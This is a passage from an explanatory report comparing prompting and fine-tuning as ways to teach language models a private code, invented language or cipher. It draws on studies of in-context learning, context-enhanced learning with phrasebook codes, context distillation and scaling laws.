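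Fine-tuning lost its lead over prompting when models were tested on altered versions of the language. The researchers changed one rule, so that 1 2 3 became 1 3 2, then two rules, and so on up to five. Models that had learned only from the original strings had to distinguish valid strings in the altered languages from invalid ones. The two methods performed about equally, and both did well only when one rule had changed. A low score isn't necessarily a failure, since a model that has fully learned the original rules should treat 1 3 2 as a mistake. Still, neither method seems to prepare a model for a code in which several rules have changed.

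### Facts made of nonsense words

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, asked whether a model can use new information in ways its examples don't show. They mostly tested Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one experiment, they taught it a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each repeated in ten training examples with different opening words. The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Prompting did better than fine-tuning, but not by a large margin.

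The difference was much bigger on an older set of sentences about fictional celebrities. The model was given sentences with a name followed by a description, such as the director of a certain film, and had to pick the right name for a description from four options. It was right nearly every time with all the sentences in the prompt, but after fine-tuning it was almost always wrong, far worse than guessing. The fine-tuned model kept choosing names that had come after a description in training, whatever the question.

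But prompting did much worse on the celebrity test when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense words. They suggest that models perform poorly with long prompts full of meaningless words. The rare-token result is consistent with this explanation. Most private codes look like nonsense too, so prompting may have a smaller advantage with them than with ordinary names.

The researchers also tested syllogisms. From "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model should conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning on 69 such examples brought the model above chance, but prompting did much better. Some syllogisms are easy to complete by association because related words keep appearing together, and the fine-tuned model may have learned only those associations.

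The largest experiment comes close to teaching a codebook. Lampinen and colleagues took real facts about 110 kinds of animals and objects and replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with invented words, so that dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". They wrote 2,200 short articles in this vocabulary. The model had to work out, for example, that gruds are rony because gruds are abmes and abmes are rony, but it never had to translate anything.

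Prompting did moderately better than fine-tuning on these tests. Both did poorly on categories for which the articles gave only one fact, the larger group that the category belongs to. Unlike in the celebrity test, the fine-tuned model did somewhat better than chance at reversing facts, probably because other facts helped. For example, training on the fact that eagles have wings gives a model some basis for connecting eagles with birds, even if it never learned that connection in the direction tested.

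The two methods did not always use the same data. Long prompts confused the model, so for the largest datasets the researchers put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt. Prompting therefore did better with less data, although many of the omitted documents repeated facts found elsewhere.

### An invented kind of calculus

Facts are only part of a code, since a reader also has to carry out a procedure. Lampinen and colleagues invented one that looks like taking a derivative but follows different rules, and called the results "derivatoids". Among the rules are these:

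| Expression | Its derivatoid |
|---|---|
| bˣ | xᵇ |
| sin(x) | meep(x) |
| u × v | v × u + (derivatoid of u) × (derivatoid of v) |

Take 35ˣ × sin(x). The derivatoid of 35ˣ is x³⁵ and that of sin(x) is meep(x), so the answer is

sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x).

The model saw only problems and answers and had to work out the rules. Some combinations, such as an exponential multiplied by a logarithm, appeared only in the test. With few examples, such as four or eight, prompting generally did better than fine-tuning. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning improved steadily, while prompting's score hardly changed. Both did about as well on the new combinations as on the familiar ones.

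This evidence is only preliminary. For each number of examples, the researchers tried 3,000 different prompts but fine-tuned the model on only three different sets, because training is expensive. They also scored each answer by how much it overlapped with the correct one. Half of the right answer to a multiplication problem is the original expression in a different order, so a model could earn part of the score without knowing any of the other rules. That may be one reason prompting did well after a few examples and then stopped improving.

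### Adding the model's own inferences

If a model can draw an inference from text in its prompt but not from text it was trained on, it can write out the inference and then be trained on it. Lampinen and colleagues used two prompts to generate such inferences. In one, they asked a language model to restate and reverse each sentence, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". In the other, they gave the model the whole training set and asked what followed from one document when combined with the rest.

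After they added these statements to the original training data, the fine-tuned model did nearly perfectly on the celebrity test and often did better than prompting on the others. For the derivatoids, adding a short comment before each answer about which kinds of function the problem combined helped with eight examples, but less with four. Putting the comment after the answer didn't help. The comment may therefore have worked by letting the model reason before answering rather than by improving what it learned in training.

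*New News* (Park, Zhang and Tanaka, 2025) reports a similar result for 75 invented news items. One item defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question then asked for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters answered well when the item was in the prompt but poorly after fine-tuning on it. The most effective remedy was to have the model write questions about the item and answer them with the item in the prompt, then train it on the questions and answers alone. On the mathematics and coding items, the larger models did almost as well after this training as they did with the item in the prompt. Training on reworded items was much less effective.

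The training data for a private code can be much larger than what a person has to write. A teacher with a dictionary and a hundred sentences could have a model reverse the sentences, recombine the words and invent exercises. The extra examples add no new information about the key, but they make the existing information easier to learn in training. The trained model would also learn any mistakes in them.

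### Why the results seem to disagree

Fine-tuning did better than prompting for Ghosh and colleagues, but worse for Lampinen and colleagues. The number of examples explains part of the difference. Prompting did better on derivatoids with a handful of examples, while fine-tuning's largest leads on digit strings came with many more.

Stopping after one pass puts fine-tuning at a disadvantage, but Lampinen and colleagues made about 100 passes over eight derivatoid examples, using 100 updates in batches of eight. They kept the best version, chosen using additional problems that a learner with only eight examples wouldn't have. Repeating the examples still wasn't enough for fine-tuning, which in this case needed more distinct ones.

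The kind of test probably matters most. Ghosh and colleagues tested new strings made by the same rules as the training strings, so a model could do well by learning the pattern. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested conclusions that the training text implied but never stated. The scoring method matters less, because both studies compared the probabilities of right and wrong strings or statements, except for the derivatoids.

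*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with real codebooks, shows how large this difference can be. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on 4,096 codebooks, each giving codes for the same 40 symbols. Some training documents listed a codebook's entries, some contained a message with its coded form, and some had both. For certain codebooks, several entries appeared in the list but never in a message.

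The model could recite those entries when given the codebook's name, and it could encode with them when the list was in the prompt. Without the list, it got almost none of the encodings right. The same kind of model did very well when the researchers put relevant training documents back in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, but it had also been trained with such documents in context.

Such a model could recite the codebook but fail to write a message with the unused entries, so a tester who tried only one of these tasks could easily misjudge how well it knows the code. The experiment used a small model with no knowledge of English. Large pretrained models can sometimes apply facts that were only stated in their training data, but usually unreliably. Fine-tuning data for a private code should therefore include examples that use each entry, preferably for both reading and writing,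 as well as a dictionary.

### Which route needs less data

Even when the test resembles the training examples, the better route can change as the examples accumulate. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, gave Gemma-2 models the same examples by both routes on 23 reasoning tasks. They also tried a combination, fine-tuning the model on prompts that already contained several solved examples and then using similar prompts in the test. These are the average scores for the 9-billion-parameter model:

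| Method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 57.1% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Combination | 68.7% | 78.7% |

Prompting did better than fine-tuning with 30 examples but much worse with 150, because it had stopped improving. Combining the two did better than either alone, and with 30 examples it nearly matched fine-tuning on 150. These tasks have been public since 2022, so the model may have been trained on some of them, and the number of examples at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting could be different for a private code.

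Another test in the same study looks more like a cipher. The model reads a string of 20 zeros and ones and must write a sequence of "Even" and "Odd" that tracks the digits' parity. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma-2 got at best about 2% of the strings completely right, even with 300 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning reached 100% with about 100 examples, and combining fine-tuning with prompting needed only about 30. So a fixed mechanical rule can take fewer examples to teach by fine-tuning than by prompting, at least when the model has to answer without reasoning first.

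Translation gave the opposite result. Bornschein and colleagues used a collection of 1,000 sentence pairs to teach Gemma-2 27B to translate between English and languages such as Kurdish. For translation into Kurdish, the combination was only slightly better than prompting, and more pairs added little. For translation into English, both kinds of fine-tuning did slightly worse than prompting. The researchers suspect that the model relied mainly on what it had learned in pretraining and that the pairs were too few to improve it much. This fits the Quenya and Klingon training, where the first several hundred pairs had barely any effect.

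The amount of data at which tuning overtakes prompting also depends on how well the model learns from a prompt. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports a case in which three examples in the prompt did as well as tuning on 5,000, although tuning overtook prompting as the data increased. Reasoning models can get even more out of a few examples. *MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for instance by making "+" mean multiplication or by swapping two digits wherever they occur. GPT-5 answered 73.7% of questions correctly after 8 examples and 87.7% after 512. Qwen2.5 72B, an older model, went from 40.9% to 51.3%. With no examples, both scored about 20%, because ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer to about a fifth of the questions.

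The *MatheMagic* experiment did not fine-tune GPT-5 on the same examples, so it doesn't establish whether fine-tuning or prompting would have worked better. But it shows that results from Gemma-2 may greatly underestimate how much a reasoning model can learn from a short prompt. Most of GPT-5's improvement came from the first eight examples.

Prompting is likely to need less data when there are a few dozen examples or fewer, when the model is good at learning from prompts, or when it has to use the code in ways that the examples don't show. For example, prompting suits a page of paired text in a simple cipher, because the model can use the same pairs to read and to write the cipher. Fine-tuning is likely to need less data when there are at least a hundred or so consistent examples, the test closely resembles them, and training can repeat them many times. It also has an advantage when the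 code uses symbols that are rare in pretraining. A private language probably needs thousands of sentence pairs before fine-tuning is worthwhile, unless the teacher can turn a smaller set into many useful exercises.

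## Training with the code's rules in view

During fine-tuning, a teacher can put a code's rules in the prompt next to the text to translate. The teacher grades only the translation, so the model never practises writing out the rules. The teacher then removes the rules bit by bit until the model must translate without them. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, call this context-enhanced learning and compare it to people solving problems with a textbook open, without trying to memorise it.

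### A code made of phrasebooks

Zhu and colleagues designed a code called multi-level translation for their experiments. It uses a series of invented alphabets of equal size. A one-to-one table, called a phrasebook, matches every possible pair of letters in one alphabet with a pair in the next. Each step of the code moves the first letter of the text to the end, splits the text into pairs and replaces each pair using that step's phrasebook. The full code has d steps, each with its own phrasebook.

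This two-step example uses four rules from one of the researchers' prompts:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Start | HE AD |
| Move the first letter to the end | EA DH |
| Apply the first phrasebook (EA → KJ, DH → IO) | KJ IO |
| Move the first letter to the end | JI OK |
| Apply the second phrasebook (JI → VS, OK → QW) | VS QW |

The V in the result depends on all four letters of HEAD, because it comes from J and I, J comes from E and A, and I comes from D and H. Each further step adds two letters, so in a five-step code every coded letter depends on ten letters of plaintext. Without the shift, the steps would be equivalent to a single table of letter pairs, which is much easier to learn.

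The experiments used five steps and alphabets of 8 or 10 letters. An 8-letter alphabet has 64 pairs, so there are 64! possible phrasebooks, and specifying one takes about 296 bits. Specifying all five takes about 1,480 bits, nearly 17 times as many as the key to a letter substitution. The 320 rules fill about a page when written out.

### Removing the rules

Zhu and colleagues first taught Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, to use phrasebooks by fine-tuning it on random sets of them, with only one example from each set so that it couldn't memorise any. Initially the model wrote out the text after every step. The researchers gradually replaced these intermediate texts with filler tokens, which let the model keep computing without writing out the steps.

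They then chose one fixed set of phrasebooks as the code to teach, and trained the prepared model on 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples. Each example was a random string of 20 to 40 letters with its translation, and the model saw it only once. The test prompts contained no rules. These are the versions they compared:

| Rules in the training prompts | Result without rules |
|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | Needed about ten times as many examples as gradual removal |
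| The rules each text needs, plus some others, with the share removed rising from 0 to 100% | Learned fastest |
| The rules each text needs, with a random 20% always missing | Learned, but more slowly than with gradual removal |
| All the rules each text needs, every time | About the same as guessing |
| Wrong rules, gradually removed | About the same as guessing |
| Correct rules, gradually removed, but with an unprepared model | About the same as guessing |

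With gradual removal, 50,000 examples were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on the 8-letter code, and 100,000 were enough for the 10-letter code. If plain fine-tuning needs ten times as many examples, it would take between 500,000 and a million. That estimate is rough because Zhu and colleagues also describe the code as too difficult for this model to learn by plain fine-tuning.

The model that always had 80% of the rules in its prompt during training did surprisingly well when tested with none. It had never trained with all the rules missing, so it must have learned them separately and then combined them.

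The prompts also included some rules that none of the training texts required, and the model could not translate new texts that used those rules. So it learned a rule only if the training texts required it and the prompts sometimes left it out. The small transformer that Lampinen and colleagues trained on codebooks had a similar problem with entries that never appeared in a message.

Removing instructions from the prompt during training isn't always best. In *ARC* (2026), models were trained with instructions about which strategy to use, and those that had the instructions in every training prompt did best when tested without them. This may not hold for a private code, because a model may be able to choose a sensible strategy by itself but can't guess the code's rules.

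### What the tenfold saving leaves out

Preparing the model took 300,000 examples for the 8-letter code and a million for the 10-letter code, six to ten times as many as it then took to teach the code. The plain fine-tuning runs started from the same prepared model, so the tenfold saving excludes these examples for both methods.

For someone with a single code to teach, most of the work is therefore in the preparation. Preparation becomes worthwhile with several codes of the same kind, because the model has to learn to use phrasebooks only once. A more capable model might follow phrasebooks without any preparation. The preparation examples contain nothing about the final code's phrasebooks, so they don't add to the amount of text that must exist in that code.

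Even 50,000 examples is far more than the size of the key requires. Each letter of an 8-letter alphabet carries three bits, so a 30-letter translation provides at most 90 bits, and 17 translations could in principle provide all 1,480 bits of the key. The examples also have to use every rule. Each step looks up 15 pairs in a 30-letter text, so using all 64 rules in a phrasebook takes about 20 such texts on average, by the coupon-collector sum. A learner with unlimited computing power could probably learn the code from a few dozen examples, while plain fine-tuning needs roughly half a million.

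The prompts supply the key, so the model doesn't have to work it out. The model still took up to 50,000 examples to store 320 rules, or about 156 per rule. A model might need fewer if it saw each example several times, but the researchers didn't test this.

### Why the rules help

Suppose a learner knows every rule in the HEAD example except EA → KJ. It can use the second phrasebook in reverse to turn VSQW into JIOK, then undo the shift to get KJIO. This one example is enough to show that EA must become KJ. If the second phrasebook is also missing, the learner can't tell what the first one produced, because many combinations of rules would turn HEAD into VSQW.

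Fine-tuning has a similar difficulty. Each update changes the model's weights along the gradient, the direction that would have made the right answer more likely. The gradient points clearly towards a missing rule if it is the only one missing. But when many are missing, the best change for one rule depends on others that the model also has wrong, so the gradient no longer points clearly towards any of them.

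Zhu and colleagues used a simplified model, with a separate table of weights for each step, to measure how often the gradient pointed most strongly to the correct rule. This happened less often as they removed more rules, and even less often when the missing rules came from several phrasebooks. Averaging over more examples helped but couldn't fully make up for the missing rules.

### A limit on learning from examples alone

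Zhu and colleagues also proved that, for a certain class of learner, the number of examples needed without the rules can grow exponentially with the number of steps. For alphabets of n letters and a code of d steps, it is at least

n^(cd),

where c is some positive constant.

The theorem applies to statistical query learners, which can query only averages over the examples, such as how often the coded text starts with V when the plaintext starts with H. They have no access to individual examples, and each average they receive may be slightly off.

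The proof relies on the fact that two codes with random phrasebooks usually have nothing in common. For two-letter alphabets, the probability that the first coded letters are correlated is at most

1/3 × (7/9)^(d − 1),

which is 12% for five steps and 0.3% for twenty. A deep code therefore has a huge number of possible keys that are all unrelated to one another. Ruling out one of them reveals almost nothing about the rest, so a learner that works from averages has to try a large share of them.

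This doesn't explain why plain fine-tuning needed so many examples for a five-step code, because the theorem doesn't give a value for c. In the two-letter proof, the guaranteed number of unrelated codes grows by only about 13% per step, which is almost no guarantee at five steps. The researchers trained Llama only on five-step codes, so their results don't show whether the advantage of seeing the rules grows with the number of steps.

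The theorem also doesn't cover every way of learning. Fine-tuning resembles a statistical query learner because it averages gradients over batches of examples. But Abbe, Kamath and colleagues showed in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) that the two are equivalent only when the batches are large and the calculations imprecise. With precise enough calculations, gradient descent can in principle imitate any method that learns from individual examples.

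Some of those methods are much better at this kind of problem. In parity, a standard example, the learner must work out which positions in a string of zeros and ones determine whether the answer is odd or even. As *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains, statistical query learners can't do this efficiently, but Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can.

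The two-letter version of multi-level translation has the same weakness. Zhu and colleagues show that its phrasebooks only copy letters, flip them, or check whether two letters differ. Every coded letter is therefore a parity of some plaintext letters, possibly flipped, and a program could work out the whole code from a handful of examples. This shortcut doesn't work for random phrasebooks with eight letters, but it shows that the exponential difficulty comes from the learning method, not a lack of information.

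The researchers also proved that the rules help, under stricter conditions. In the simplified model, a search procedure that removes one rule at a time needs an amount of text that grows only in proportion to n⁶ × d log d. For gradient descent, they proved a similar result only for two-step codes and conjectured it for deeper ones. They proved the exponential advantage only in the simplified model, and the advantage they measured in Llama was tenfold.

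In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a related task that chains together k hidden rearrangements. Statistical query learners need exponentially many examples if they see only full-length chains. When the training data also includes shorter chains, gradient descent can learn the task efficiently, whether the shorter chains come first or are mixed in with the longer ones.

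In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed the written steps of a calculation instead of the rules. They proved that a simplified transformer can learn parities this way, although learning them directly is computationally hard. But in their experiments on other tasks, models got worse at unusual inputs as the researchers removed more of the steps. Zhu and colleagues tested their models only on random strings like those in training, so they could have missed a similar weakness.

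### Where the rules end up

Llama 3.2 3B processes text through 28 layers in turn. To see where the prepared model used each phrasebook, Zhu and colleagues altered the phrasebooks in the prompt one at a time and looked for the first layer whose output changed. Later phrasebooks affected later layers. Altering rules that the text didn't need had almost no effect.

They then looked for the rules in the weights of the fully trained model. They copied a few neighbouring layers from it into the prepared model and left one phrasebook out of the prompt. If the combined model still translated correctly, the copied layers must have contained the missing phrasebook. Each phrasebook was stored in its own small group of layers, which ended where the prepared model had started to read that phrasebook from the prompt. The model also needed fewer examples to store the later phrasebooks, probably because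 mistakes in the last steps affect the answer more directly.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether someone could recover the rules by asking the model to complete them. They gave the text of the phrasebooks to a model trained on the 10-letter code and checked the probabilities it assigned to the right-hand side of each rule, such as "C D" after "a b ->". They repeated this with the rules in 20 random orders.

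A random guess is right 1% of the time, since there are 100 possible pairs. The model's most likely answer was never right for the first four phrasebooks and was right 0.2% of the time for the fifth. When the researchers allowed only letters from the correct alphabet, the rate for the first four rose to 1.7%. In other training runs it reached about 3%, which they take as a sign that the rules are at least slightly detectable.

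The earlier rules in the list stay visible, and no pair appears twice on the right-hand side. Someone who knew nothing about the code could therefore be right about 5.2% of the time by guessing only pairs not already used. A rate of 3% could come from partly avoiding repeats, without any memory of the rules, so 1% is the wrong comparison.

The low scores aren't good evidence that the rules are hidden, either. The model had never trained on completing phrasebooks, and it did worse than simple elimination would have, so it was probably bad at this task. The researchers tried only one way of asking for the rules, so the test shows only that this way fails. Their experiment with copied layers had already shown that the weights contain the rules, and the model translated almost perfectly whenever it received the usual prompt.

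### From a written description to the weights

Phrasebooks make it easy to produce any number of correct examples, but someone with a grammar book may have very few. One solution is context distillation, which *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) describes as a method where the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher has the written material in its prompt and the student doesn't. Training changes the student's weights to make its predictions match the teacher's. For each token of the answer, it reduces

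Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y)),

where p(y) is the probability that the teacher gives to a possible next token y, and q(y) is the student's. The sum is zero when the two agree completely. This method needs no answer key, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

This method does need questions for the teacher to answer, because training on the material itself isn't enough. *Cartridges* found that a model trained directly on a document could memorise it perfectly but got worse at answering varied questions about it.

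*SIEVE* describes how to generate those questions from the written material and as few as three examples. A model splits the material into separate rules or facts, picks a few that could apply together, and writes a question that requires them. The teacher then answers with only the relevant rules or facts in its prompt, and the student learns to give the same answer without them.

The three examples mainly show the model what a question should look like. In the largest experiments, the method generated 16,000 questions from them. For Kalamang, the method also used about 50,000 tokens of the benchmark's material, including the translated sentences, and the model was trained on the questions five times, for 80,000 presentations. "Three examples" therefore counts only the questions a person has to write, and the model learns from much more data.

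The results on Kalamang were modest. Qwen3-8B scored 15.9 on chrF when translating into English with no knowledge of the language, 19.1 after training with the *Cartridges* method, and 24.5 with *SIEVE*. The researchers say in one place that the *SIEVE* score matches the model's score with the material in its prompt, and in another that it falls short. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025), the larger GPT-4.1 scored much higher on Kalamang, at 58.2, with a grammar and translated sentences in the prompt.

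*SIEVE* did better on an invented set of 30 shop discounts, which is closer to a small private code. The model had to calculate the price of a shopping basket without seeing the discount rules. Its accuracy was 3% after training on three questions and only 36% after training on about 8,000 generated ones, or more than 250 per rule. When the teacher saw all 30 rules for every question instead of only the relevant ones, the model's accuracy was 30%.

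An older model, Llama 3.1 8B, got only 4.5% of the prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after training. The unprepared model in the phrasebook experiments failed in the same way. A model that can't follow the rules when they are in its prompt has little to gain from training with them there.

The rules can also help to create training sentences without ever appearing in the fine-tuning prompts. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash replace words in real Kalamang sentences, following rules from the grammar book. They then fine-tuned the same model on the results. These are its chrF++ scores for translating into English:

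| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 11.3 |
| Fine-tuning on about 760 real sentence pairs | 12.7 |
| Fine-tuning on generated sentences, average of 32 versions | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning on generated sentences, best version | 21.5 |
| Sections of the grammar book in the prompt | 27.8 |

The real sentences barely helped, much like the first 600 pairs in the Klingon training. Generated sentences helped more, and the training sets contained from about 1,900 to 7,660 of them. The best of 32 versions probably scored highest partly by luck, and it still did worse than putting parts of the book in the prompt.

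A model that has absorbed written material through training can perform worse when that material is also in its prompt. *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that this often happens after context distillation, even on questions the model already answers correctly without the material. A model that has learned a private code in this way might therefore translate less accurately with the codebook in its prompt.

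## How the data needed changes with model size

A larger model could have three advantages over a smaller one in learning a code. It could start with a higher score, improve more with each example, or reach a higher score before extra examples stop helping. This invented table compares a small model with three larger ones, each of which has only one of these advantages:

| Model | No examples | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
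|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Large, higher start | 30 | 34 | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Large, faster learning | 10 | 40 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Large, higher ceiling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

The larger model starts with a higher score but gains only 4 points from the first 100 examples, while the small model gains 10. The larger model still reaches a score of 40 with less data because it starts closer to 40. A study that reports only how much data each model needs to reach 40 therefore doesn't show whether a model learned faster or just started higher. A higher starting score should matter least for a private code, since no model has seen the key before training.

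### Size and data in pretraining

The idea that larger models need less data comes from research on pretraining. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

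They fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens. With the constants from their separate fits for size and data, it is roughly

L = [(8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.8 + 5.4 × 10¹³ / D]^0.095.

By this formula, a model with a billion parameters needs about 530 million tokens to match a model with 100 million parameters trained on a billion tokens.

The saving depends on having plenty of text. The larger model's loss is 16% lower with unlimited data but only about 0.2% lower with 22 million tokens, because the second term in the brackets is then so large that the first hardly matters. Data on a private code is nearly always scarce, so a model trained from scratch will usually get almost no benefit from extra size.

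### Data saved by transfer

*Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained from scratch on Python code with models pretrained on English text and then fine-tuned on Python. With a small, fixed amount of Python, the models trained from scratch stopped improving as they got larger, while the pretrained ones kept improving.

The researchers expressed the benefit of pretraining as an amount of data, D_T. This is how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, training from scratch, to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, the results followed

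D_T = k × D_F^a × N^b,

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings. For models pretrained on text, k is 19,000, a is 0.18 and b is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python:

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

According to the law, pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues estimated about 1,000 times from their graph of the measured results, so the law can be off by a factor of two for a single model.

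Under this law, a model ten times larger would have a D_T 2.4 times as large, while ten times as much Python fine-tuning data would raise D_T by a factor of only 1.5. It would take roughly 100 times as much fine-tuning data to raise D_T as much as a tenfold increase in model size does.

### Whether the law should hold for a private code

Hernandez and colleagues measured transfer only to Python and said it was unclear whether other kinds of data would follow the same pattern. The constants also depended on the pretraining data. When they pretrained on half text and half code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and a fell to 0.096, while b stayed the same. In the example above, this mix would replace nearly four times as much Python data.

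The law must fail for a random key when there is very little data. The researchers extended it down to a single character of Python and estimated that, for a model the size of GPT-3, pretraining on text helped as much as training on 370 million characters of Python. That is plausible for Python, whose comments and names contain English words, but it can't be true of a random letter substitution. No pretrained model can infer the key from one coded letter, whereas a model trained on 370 million characters of coded text could predict more of it quite well. The benefit of pretraining should therefore start near zero and rise steeply once there is enough coded text to infer the key.

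The law also describes how well a model predicts text. As the experiment with two copies of English showed, a model can predict coded text well without connecting it to anything it has learned in English.

The amount of extra data needed to make up for a smaller model is very different on other tasks. In *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters*, Kirstain, Lewis and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned models with between 77 million and 3 billion parameters on 32 to 2,048 examples of 12 tasks. On most tasks, an 800-million-parameter model with four times the data roughly matched the 3-billion-parameter one. Under the Python law, the smaller model would have needed about 16 times the data.

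The exception was answering factual questions from memory. On one set of trivia questions, going from 32 to 2,048 examples changed scores by less than 2 points, but each of the two largest increases in model size roughly doubled scores. Larger models remember more facts from pretraining, and a few thousand trivia questions can't supply the missing ones. Examples of a private code do supply its key, so more data should be able to make up for a smaller model size, provided that the model is capable enough to use the data.

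### Prior and efficiency in the prompt

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula for learning from examples in a prompt. It treats the model as choosing between tasks it already knows, and each new example as evidence about which task is the right one. The probability the model gives to the next correct example, after n examples, is

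(r × P^(Kn+1) + (1 − r) × Q^(Kn+1)) / (r × P^(Kn) + (1 − r) × Q^(Kn)).

The prior, r, is the probability the model gives to the right task before seeing any examples. P is the probability it would give to a correct example if it gave the right task a probability of 1, and Q is the probability it would give to the same example under the wrong tasks. K is the learning efficiency, or how much evidence the model takes from each example.

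If P is 0.8, Q is 0.2 and K is 1, each example makes the right task four times as likely relative to the others, which is 2 bits of evidence. With a prior of one in a hundred, the right task becomes the most likely after four examples. With a prior of one in a million, it takes about 10, and with one in 26!, the chance of guessing a random letter key, about 44. So a tiny prior isn't in itself a great obstacle. Halving K doubles the number of examples needed in each case.

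Each term corresponds to a possible advantage of a larger model. A higher r gives a higher start, a higher K gives faster learning, and P is the ceiling. Size can't raise the prior for any particular random key, because all keys are equally likely. A larger model could still need fewer pairs to assign a high probability to a letter substitution, or could get more evidence from each pair.

A model with a tiny prior on a task can still learn it from enough examples, but a model with a prior of zero never learns it. The small transformer trained on 32-letter Vigenère keywords behaved almost as if it had a prior of zero on 20-letter keywords. The formula also assumes that all examples are equally informative, which is false for a code because a sentence with no new letters adds nothing to a lookup table.

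Arora and colleagues tested the formula on small models, trained from scratch with equal computing power on sequences from five artificial sources. Models with one or two layers didn't learn from the prompt. For models with 3 to 16 layers, they fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve and used it to predict the rest. The typical error was 4.9% of the average value, compared with 6.2% for a simple power law. Longer examples increased learning efficiency, particularly in larger models.

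They then fine-tuned the models on only one of the five sources. After enough training, the models' prior shifted abruptly towards that source, and larger models needed more training before this happened. If the same is true of codes, a large model might need more fine-tuning before it expects coded text by default. But the largest of these models had 114 million parameters, and choosing among five familiar sources is much easier than finding one of 26! possible keys.

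### Coded reviews and digit strings

Fang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on their partly coded texts. These are averages over the six prompt sizes they tried, with the gap again measured against the random control:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the code, 8B | Accuracy with the code, 70B | Gap, 8B (points) | Gap, 70B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 62.5% | 73.5% | 3.4 | 3.9 |
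| Amazon | 72.9% | 81.9% | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| HellaSwag | 32.9% | 42.6% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| WinoGrande | 55.0% | 70.7% | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The 70B model was 9 to 16 points more accurate than the 8B model on every dataset, but it was also better on the control, probably because it made better use of the words left in English. Its gap was slightly larger than the 8B model's on three datasets and clearly smaller on the Amazon reviews. On those reviews, the 8B model's gap grew as examples were added, while the 70B model's stayed between 3.4 and 4.9 points.

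The larger model had less room to improve on those reviews, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. With 50 shots, the fixed code removed 37% of the 8B model's errors on the control and only 21% of the 70B model's. On the film reviews in SST-2, it removed 16% of the 8B model's errors and 23% of the 70B model's. In these results, the larger model started ahead but had no consistent advantage in learning the code.

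The digit strings contain no English for a model to rely on. All 18 models that Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned, from 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, ended up almost perfect, which hides any difference in the best they could do. But the results with fewer strings didn't depend much on size either. The largest model did best at fine-tuning in only a few model families.

Size helped more often with prompting. With prompts of up to 32 strings, the largest model did best in the Qwen, Llama-2 and Pythia families. But Mistral's 7B model did better than its 12B one, and Gemma-2's 2B model did better than its 9B one. Qwen's smallest model, at 0.5B, also did better than the 12B Mistral. The researchers expect prompting to improve in models above 13B parameters, which they didn't test.

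### Invented languages at different sizes

The clearest sign that larger models learn faster comes from the invented languages. Jeong and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on two smaller Qwen3.5 models, with the same training settings for all three. The table shows roughly how many training tokens each model needed to reach 40 on chrF++, estimated from the scores published for each doubling of the data:

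| Task | 2B model | 4B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Quenya | 216,000 | 156,000 | 121,000 |
| Reading Quenya | 148,000 | 113,000 | 92,000 |
| Writing Klingon | 513,000 | 410,000 | 346,000 |
| Reading Klingon | 351,000 | 303,000 | 235,000 |

The 9B model needed 33% to 44% less data than the 2B model. To learn to write Quenya, it needed about 3,300 sentence pairs, compared with about 5,800 for the 2B model.

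The 9B model's head start in writing Quenya was too small to explain its later lead. Before training, it scored 8.6 and the 2B model scored 7.7. The gap grew to 9.7 points after 131,072 tokens, then shrank to 4.4 by the end of training. This looks like the "faster learning" row in the invented table. None of the curves had levelled off, so they don't show whether the models would have reached the same ceiling.

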